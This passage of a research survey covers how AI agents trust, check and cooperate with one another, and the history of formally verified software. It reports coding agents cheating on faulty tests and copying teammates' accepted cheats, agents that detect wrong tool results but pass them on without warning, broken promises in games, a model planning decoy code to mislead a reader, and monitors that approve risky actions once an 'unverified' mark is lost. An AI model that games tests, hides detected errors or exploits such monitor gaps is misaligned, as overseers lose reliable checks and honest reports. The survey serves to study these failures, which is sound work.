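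Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, the partner, followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. Because some models are more cautious than others, Chen compared each model with a version of itself without memory of earlier games. The table shows how many checks the three agents made per game, excluding games in which the partner was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Memory, partner always right | Memory, partner wrong in the first game |
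|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85% when they had a reliable partner. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was smaller, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether it is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed.

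After a single failure in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as it did without memory. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner, and Opus and GPT-5.1 fell in between. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% without memory, while Opus and Sonnet directed only about a quarter of theirs at that partner.

Failures had a larger effect when they were close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that was wrong in games 1 and 2, but only 24% at one that was wrong in games 1 and 5, although both had failed twice. An agent could also lose trust in a partner after coming to rely on it. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game, nearly twice as many as with a reliable partner.

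Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never learned to trust, had the lowest score in every scenario, at about 0.7 to 1.2 coins per agent per game. GPT-5.1 had the highest, at 2.6 to 3.8. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. The rules partly explain this, because they penalize hesitation so heavily that even GPT-5.1 had 68% of its deaths in such rounds. Flash was also the oldest model and may have played badly for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of requiring agents to check everything when delay is harmful.

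The four models that learned to trust were among the leading models of early 2026, but newer ones have replaced them. Chen ran each condition only five or ten times, with simple arithmetic puzzles and a scripted partner, so the differences between models are less certain than the general pattern.

Agents in this game base their trust only on past games. They had to play several games before they could save coins, and the partner failed in game 4 despite a good record. A proof that the partner's answers are always correct would make it safe to skip checking them from the first game, even for an agent with no memory. However, the proof would remove only the checks on that partner. Opus without memory made 4.86 checks a game, and about a quarter of them, roughly 1.2, were on the partner.

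Models might recheck a component even after it has been formally verified, because some models buy tests they don't need. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test either of two collaborators before starting work. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to test neither, but six of the seven models often bought a test anyway. In 17 scenarios, neither test would have reduced later costs even if it had been free.

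### When the word "unverified" disappears

An agent that does not check a claim itself needs to know whether anyone else has. This verification status often appears as a phrase in a message, and a summary of the message can easily omit it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured the effects of this omission.

Hu tested monitors, which are models that approve or refuse actions proposed by other agents. The main test used 40 actions that would be acceptable with permission but risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. Each action came with one of four notes. The table shows how often four of the eleven monitors approved the actions.

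| What the note says about authorization | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 24.3% | 77.0% | 39.5% |
| "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" | 8.9% | 5.2% | 48.0% | 6.0% |
| "this action is authorized" | 97.5% | 60.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" | 97.8% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% |

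When the "unverified" mark disappeared, Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate rose from 9% to 98%. Some other monitors changed little, but only because they already approved almost any action that came with a claim of authorization. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, approved 4% of actions when the note did not mention authorization and 99% when the note included a claim of authorization marked as unverified.

The results in the last two rows are the most worrying for anyone who hopes verification will be rewarded. Monitors accepted an unverified claim about as often as a verified one, so an agent gained almost nothing by having its claim verified.

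The bare claim also leaves out who made it, so the second and third notes differ by more than one word. But naming a source did not have the same effect as marking the claim unverified. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of actions when the note called the claim "requester-reported" and 16% when it said "UNVERIFIED".

Hu then had other models summarize marked notes or shorten them for storage in memory. The summaries lost the status in 10% to 13% of cases, and the stored notes lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. When notes passed through both steps, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the mark was intact. A better summarizer kept the wording 98% of the time, but the two monitors tested with it still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries often stated the authorization first and moved the caveat to the end.

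Monitors still judged requests poorly when the mark was kept. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, refused all 16 harmless requests in the test as well as the risky ones. Instructing monitors to accept only verified authorization fixed the problem in two models, made it worse in a third, and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests.

Hu concludes that systems should attach verification status to the specific claim as structured data, and that the monitor should read this data before approving anything. The signed records that Ghosh attaches to messages are one way to do this. Hu did not build or test such a system.

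The nine open models are small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and like GPT-4o-mini they date from 2024. Today's best models probably write more faithful summaries and may be more suspicious of claims made without evidence. But the problem may not have gone away, because the approval rate rose most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much newer than the other ten models.

### Wrong results from tools

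A tool's output usually arrives without any indication of whether it has been verified. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tests whether 14 models notice errors deliberately introduced into the outputs of three tools. The last column covers only cases in which the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Alteration | Agent adopted the error | Agent adopted it despite knowing the answer |
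|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Results rewritten to support a plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarizes documents | One main claim replaced with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Numbers scaled up or down by a factor of up to 2, half of them with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is stronger evidence than the third that agents rely on tools too much. Agents adopted 12.6% of search answers that belonged to an unrelated question, such as a result that gave the name of Germany's chancellor as "11". The third column alone does not show overreliance, because it is often sensible to prefer a search result to one's own memory.

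Sometimes the model detected the problem but passed on the error anyway. When two Qwen models with visible reasoning adopted a wrong number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs. In most of these runs, it also contained the correct number. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error included a warning about it. Another agent that received an answer without a warning could not tell that the first agent had detected a problem.

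The researchers repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases, and in 33% to 40% of the cases where they had answered correctly without searching. Much stronger models therefore share the weakness with search results, though none of the four is the latest from its developer. The researchers did not run this test for the other two tools.

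Prompts and labels helped a little. Across six of the models, an instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption from 75% to 70% for search, from 39% to 35% for summaries and from 40% to 30% for code, without reducing accuracy when the tools worked properly. An instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge worked better for search and summaries, but it also made models reject some correct results. With an instruction to consider reliability labels, labeling every search result "low" reduced adoption from 75% to 70%, and labeling every result "high" left it at about 75%. The labels had no significant effect without that instruction.

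These gains were probably small partly because the agents had nothing reliable to check against. The researchers also altered the results of later searches and calculations, so asking the same tool again usually produced the same error. An agent could still have detected the fault in the code executor by asking it for 2 + 2, because it would have printed a wrong answer to that too.

### Whether a tool result carries more authority than plain text

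Suppose an agent guesses that a customer has a premium account and saves the guess to memory. Days later, a memory tool returns the guess as a formatted record with a date and a reference number. Nobody has checked it, but it now looks like a fact from a database. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether this change of format affects what Claude Opus 5 believes, or at least what it answers.

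The model had to give the color code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked enough evidence. Bronder planted a wrong code in one of the messages. In the first study, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant itself. In a second study, the model gave the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 24 with the assistant's statement.

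In the third study, Bronder made the comparison fairer by telling the model in advance to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in plain text, and placing both in the same message. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when that code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. The first two studies therefore do not show that tool results have special authority. The model may have followed the record in those studies because its instructions told it to retrieve one.

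*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reports mixed evidence on whether models accept information more readily from tools than from users. Models adopted 40% of wrong numbers from the code executor but only 2% when a user supplied the same numbers in a message. With search results and summaries, they were no more likely to adopt wrong information from the tool than from the user. The comparison is imperfect because the models had no tool to call when the user supplied the information.

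Bronder's first study also tested structured status data by adding fields to some tool results, including one that marked the record as "unchecked". The model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. It also used correct records less often, giving the right code in 3 of 12 trials instead of 11 of 12. The numbers are small and Bronder changed ten fields at once, but the result is a problem for part of Hu's proposal, because a language model that reads a status field can ignore or misinterpret it, just as it can with a phrase in a message. A conventional program that blocks any action without a verified authorization would avoid this.

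The most encouraging result came from a separate run in which Opus 5 could look up the correct code with a tool. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and always gave the right answer, including in the 96 that contained a wrong code. Conditions were ideal, because the tool was free, always correct and hard to overlook. A proof checker comes fairly close to these conditions for claims that have formal proofs, so it is reasonable to hope that a strong model would use one if it were available.

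These results come from one model and one artificial task. Without the lookup tool, the model had no evidence that the planted code was wrong, so giving that code may have been a sensible way to follow instructions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the studies above, the experimenters introduced the errors, but agents can also learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

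The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used GPT-5.6-Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When lone agents saw no example but were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't told this.

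Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels to separate the effect of the cheat from the effect of its acceptance. When the cheat was recorded as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats (34%) cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the tests.

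Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of causation than the label experiments, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and did not control which other agents cheated. Cheating also varied greatly by problem. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while on another nobody cheated.

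Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% for new agents that took over with only written notes. The latter rate was not far above the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

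These results do not apply to every frontier model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of models also depends on the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 rarely did at first. It also found that some coordinating agents gave more work to a cheating agent when they could see its record of passed tests.

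Vaid's experiments show that when only final results are checked, a mistake in the check can spread. The faulty test was in effect a wrong specification, and once it had accepted one cheat, other agents took the acceptance as a sign of what the team wanted. Requiring a formal proof would rule out code that works only for the inputs in a test, but it would not correct a wrong specification, and other agents might copy whatever the proof checker accepted.

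The second problem is that an accurate check can come too late. The reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but other agents could still see the rejected work. A team should therefore check work before adding it to the shared record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before then. Deleting rejected work from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

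## Experiments on cooperation when agents can read code or sign contracts

Agents acting for different owners may each gain by cheating the other. In theory, readable code or an enforced contract can make cooperation safe, but language models might not use either. Three studies gave models these options in games with conflicting interests.

### Programs that models write to play each other

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested the model Kimi-K2 by having it write programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both sides wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, the model could read the other side's program from the previous stage. Each program also received its current opponent's code and could analyze it during play.

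One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always contains a red coin and a blue coin. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's color costs that player 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Some copies of the model had instructions only to maximize their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent wherever that helped. GPT-4o then classified the programs they wrote. Those from the deceptive copies most often tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's earlier program, and only they made much use of feints, code written mainly to mislead. The cooperative copies mostly wrote defenses and rarely tried to exploit anyone. They lost only a few points to the other two types, and the deceptive copies did not score much higher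 than their opponents. Since the deceptive copies were told to deceive, these results show that the model can deceive through code but not that it tends to.

In one Coin Game match, a deceptive copy planned a program that would simulate its opponent to predict the next move. It planned to disguise this with a decoy function named "naive_greedy_move" and a comment describing the code as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program kept some bland function names but left out the decoy, so a careful reader could still find the simulation. Misleading names and comments have no effect on a proof about what a program does.

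None of the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments relied on proof. The researchers gave them tools for searching and parsing text but no way to search for proofs, and did not use formal verification themselves. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied do cooperate on the basis of proofs, but they come from a fixed library and were not written by a model to win a game.

In a side experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the programs that came closest to being proof-based. They decided whether to cooperate by inspecting the opponent's text, using clues such as how often it contained the words "cooperate" and "defect". Pairs of these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, although the two sides had written their code independently. CliqueBot would have defected because the texts were not identical. A hostile program could pass this kind of test by repeating the word "cooperate", but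 the experiment included none.

It is also unclear how much the readable code contributed to cooperation in the main experiment. The programs analyzed their opponents' text most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works because the game lasts several rounds, and it does not need to read code. The study did not include matches with hidden code, which would have separated the effect of readable code from that of repeated play.

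Models do seem able to understand such programs. In a separate test, twelve models read 239 existing programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84% when nearly all names were scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that misjudges one program in eight has much weaker protection than FairBot gets from a proof.

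### Mechanisms that the game enforces

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether models cooperate when the rules of the game make it worthwhile. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same scores as the data swap, and three other dilemmas:

- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers choose prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, which decides whether to share the returns.
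- In the Public Goods Game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximize their own points. In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the Public Goods Game.

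An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), found that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation where traditional models did better. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect with or without reasoning. However, models do not defect in every setup. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that each either never cooperated or cooperated far more than people, who cooperate 20% to 50% of the time.

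Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. With reputation, partners change but each player sees its new partner's record. A mediator is a program that players can delegate their decision to, and a contract makes players pay each other based on what they do.

A contract for the data swap might require an agent that sends junk to give the other agent 2 points. If the other agent sends real data, sending real data still scores 2, while sending junk now scores 3 − 2 = 1. If the other agent sends junk, sending real data scores 0 + 2 = 2, while sending junk scores 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Sending real data is now the better choice in both cases.

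A mediator might publish a plan to cooperate if both players delegate to it and to defect if only one does. When one agent delegates, the other scores 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. DupocBot gets similar protection from a proof, whereas the rules of this game require the mediator to follow its plan.

The table's scores are average payoffs across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. They do not measure how often the models cooperated.

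| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation as an equilibrium, though the strongest version of this result for reputation requires the longer records. In practice, the longer records seemed to reduce cooperation slightly. Reputation is the mechanism closest to what an open market of agents would have, so its weak performance matters for delegators who plan to rely on track records.

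The last column comes from a simulation of evolutionary pressure, in which models that score well become more common over 1,000 steps but no model changes its behavior. This selection eliminates the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, and models that use the mechanism badly when there is mediation or a contract. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as its best choice but still randomized to "stay unpredictable". The near-perfect scores therefore come from the models that survive, and a delegator that meets agents of all kinds should expect scores closer to those in the first column.

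The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, the players voted, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. In the Trust Game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time.

GPT-5.2 also classified the reasons that models gave for their choices. These reasons often concerned whether the other player could be trusted when the mechanism was repetition or reputation, but hardly ever when it was mediation or contracts. This fits the distinction between trust and assurance, because an agent with an enforced contract has little need to judge its partner's character.

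The game's software adjusted the scores and made the mediator's moves, so no player could refuse to pay and no mediator could depart from its plan. The experiment therefore measures the value of a guarantee that is certain to hold. A real contract would need something like the Airlock to enforce it, and that guarantee would depend on the whole trusted base.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

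Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave agents more detailed terms to negotiate. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that color, but one player starts with all the red chips and the other with all the blue ones. A player scores 20 points for arriving plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't arrive.

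The players can promise to pay for each other's squares, but they can break these promises later. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, failed to honor 32% of such promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Players could also negotiate a binding contract before the first move. In the code version, a judge model turned their agreement into a table of who would supply the chips for which square. Both players had to approve the table, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. In the plain-language version, the judge instead reread the whole negotiation at each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the game transferred the chip.

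| What the players could use | Both arrived, all 80 boards | Both arrived, 20 boards where each needed the other |
|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 60% | 61% |
| Promises and a code contract | 79% | 79% |
| Promises and a plain-language contract | 57% | 46% |

A third kind of contract transferred points when a player arrived but did not commit anyone to pay for squares. It made little difference, and both players arrived 62% of the time across all boards. The code contract also helped less in a version of the game where players swapped chips immediately, raising the rate only from 65% to 71%. Binding terms were most useful when one player had to rely on what the other would do later.

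The judge was not the main reason for the plain-language contracts' poor results. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under these contracts, only three were errors, each involving a square near one that the contract covered. This count excludes any moves it may have wrongly refused. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, but the boards in the last column required four chips to change hands. The players had to arrange the rest through promises, and they proposed fewer than half as many with plain-language contracts as with code contracts. When they declined to make such an arrangement, they cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time with plain-language contracts and 74% of the time with code contracts.

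Agents with a plain-language contract seem to have overestimated what it covered. The code contract gave them a short list of terms to check, while the plain-language terms were scattered through a conversation. Since the game enforced both kinds, the advantage of code here probably came more from clear terms than from stronger enforcement. Wyse and colleagues did not test a plain-language contract with an agreed summary, which would help settle the question.

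Code contracts had weaknesses too. On half of the boards, one player needed help and the other could finish alone. The contract raised the weaker player's average score on these boards by 68%, but the stronger player had no significant gain. Both players did better than they could have done alone in only 6% of these cases. Many agents therefore signed contracts that were reliably enforced but did not benefit them.

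Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each player needed the other. The table shows the two players' combined score, out of a maximum of 140, averaged over who moved first.

| GPT-4.1's partner | Promises kept by the partner | Promises only | Plain-language contract | Code contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 of 81 | 132 | 86 | 120 |
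| Qwen-3-30B | 6 of 133 | 31 | 61 | 107 |

With an unreliable partner, the code contract more than tripled the combined score, and the plain-language contract doubled it. With a partner that kept every promise, both contracts lowered the score. A delegator with good reason to trust its partner may therefore do better without a contract, but it has to know which kind of partner it has. The table's results come from one game per board for each pairing and order.

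### Fixed terms and unforeseen cases

A code contract executes exactly as written, even when it contains a mistake. In a published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, one draft promised a red chip for the green goal square and left out a red square that the other player had to cross. The players noticed and corrected the draft. If they had signed it uncorrected, the other player would have needed a further promise to finish.

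Wyse and colleagues suggest that code contracts may do worse in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome. Their game could not test this because the whole board is visible from the start and never changes. If a travel contract names a hotel that later floods, a payment clause in code can only release or withhold payment. A judge could interpret the phrase "a comparable room nearby" and approve a replacement, though the traveler would then depend on the judge's opinion.

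Contracts can also combine the two approaches. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract leaves only the quality of hotels to a model, so a bad judgment can result in a poor hotel but not a higher budget. The parties still have to foresee which questions will require judgment.

### Whether a guarantee is real

The three studies suggest that models can read programs fairly well, draft terms that remove the incentive to cheat, and usually act sensibly on a guarantee that holds. None tested whether agents can verify for themselves that a guarantee is real. The experimenters' software ensured that the code each program read was the code its opponent ran, and that payments and chip transfers went through.

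Outside a laboratory, an agent might face a fake mediator that secretly works for the other player. Suppose the agent thinks a mediator is genuine with probability *q*. If it is genuine, the other player has also delegated, and delegating scores 2. If it is fake, it cooperates on the agent's behalf while the other player defects, and delegating scores 0. Acting alone and defecting scores 1 either way. The agent should delegate only if

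`2q > 1`

so *q* must be above ½. If being cheated cost 8 points instead of scoring 0, *q* would have to be above 0.9. In CoopEval *q* was always 1, so the models never had to estimate it. A proof of the mediator's plan and remote attestation of the running program could raise *q*, but only for an agent that checks them. An experiment could make some of the mediators fake, offer agents this evidence at a small price, and record whether they buy it and whether they then choose correctly.

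Agents may not check each other's claims even when they can. In the negotiation between the copies of GPT-4.1, the second player claimed that it could reach the goal without help by taking a longer route. This was false, because neither player could finish alone on that board. The first player had the board layout and a summary of the other's best path, but it agreed with the claim and added a green chip to its offer. This is a single example from an older model, but the player only had to examine a sixteen-square board to check the claim.

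## What the record of verified software shows

A delegator that pays for a verified component still carries some risk, and no formula can calculate how much. The best guide is the history of programs that came with proofs and that people then tested hard or used for years. Those programs have had plenty of bugs, mostly outside the parts the proofs covered.

### A compiler and three distributed systems

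A faulty compiler can break a program whose source code is correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues looked for such faults with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

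One of these was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code does. At the time, the proof did not cover all of the front end, which reads and simplifies the source code, and six of the errors were in the unverified part. One of them made a function return 0 instead of 1 because CompCert confused signed and unsigned numbers. Two more errors came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

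The researchers found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stage, but they found such errors in that stage of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers tested the newer version for about six processor-years and found no wrong-code errors in any stage.

Distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data, are also hard to get right because messages can get lost, repeated or delayed. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and by interfering with the network and files while the systems ran.

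| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program if the operating system sent it a signal |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed one request to take effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

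In Verdi, a client could hide a second request inside the name of the item it asked for, which made the server return wrong values for later requests. Chapar's designers had assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol errors, which are common even in mature unverified systems. They studied only three systems, all research prototypes, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. But the faulty parts usually amounted to only a few hundred lines, and a testing tool they aimed at those parts can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A delegator that already has a proof should therefore concentrate its testing on the code around the verified part.

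### Two cases from 2026

In early 2026, AI agents produced lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem is that, for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend trying to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified.

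After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs outside it. A 156-byte ZIP file that misstates the size of its contents can trigger either one. No theorems covered the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. If a header gave a file's size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

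The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If the header gives the size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, this sum wraps round to 23, and the program can write past the end of a 23-byte block. The payment tool with 32-bit totals had the same flaw. Every version of Lean 4 until then contained the bug, and every lean-zip theorem assumed that the runtime was correct.

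The main theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an agent that opens a stranger's archive needs a theorem about arbitrary files. The theorem alone also doesn't rule out a program that copies its input without compressing it.

The record of partly verified encryption libraries is disputed. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in such libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these concerned the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a formula with a wrong constant.

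Bhargavan responded for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published in February, before Kobeissi's final version. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and traced two recent bugs to an unverified fallback routine and an unverified wrapper. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in its reply, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026).

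The disagreement depends partly on whether a specification counts as verified code. No proof can show that a specification is right, so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't cover a wrong constant in the specification, but few people who read "formally verified" would expect such an error. Specification errors seem rarer than errors in unverified code. Bhargavan reports that HACL\*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, had two specification errors in nine years. Users more often found errors in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany its 135,000 lines of generated code.

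Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified encryption code and found the same types of gap in both. The developers differed in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered. A delegator needs this information to judge its remaining risk.

### The falling cost of proofs

For decades, verification was too laborious for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, and had taken 20 person-years of work. That comes to 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code.

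In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines.

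The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input and watch for failures. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems that the compiled test program will exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

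Most documents are well under the 64-megabyte limit, and other conditions matter more. The theorems apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They cover only what the fuzz tests run, and they generally don't prove that the library's answers are right.

A travel assistant on an x86 server would also run a different compiled file, which the theorem does not cover, though the fixes to the source code would still help it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a compiled x86 program on Linux. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

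The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proof established functional correctness, which is usually much harder to prove than the absence of crashes. But Claude has also proved functional correctness in some cases. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard.

### Specifications as the bottleneck

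In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification an ordinary part of software engineering. He argued that for most systems, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. Language models make proofs cheaper, and the mistakes they make in writing them do little harm because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. The models also write more and more code, which people would rather not review line by line.

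De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, makes a more ambitious forecast in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He expects engineers to rebuild encryption, databases and compilers with proofs included, and developers to choose verified components as they now choose open-source libraries.

The cost forecast is already coming true. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considered verification mainstream by November 2026. Cheaper proofs make verified tools worthwhile for smaller jobs. In the earlier example, cutting the verified tool's price from $3 to $1.60 per job would lower the loss above which it pays off from about $1,515 to about $101. Adoption is less certain. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only when there are concrete plans to get people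 to use the verified versions.

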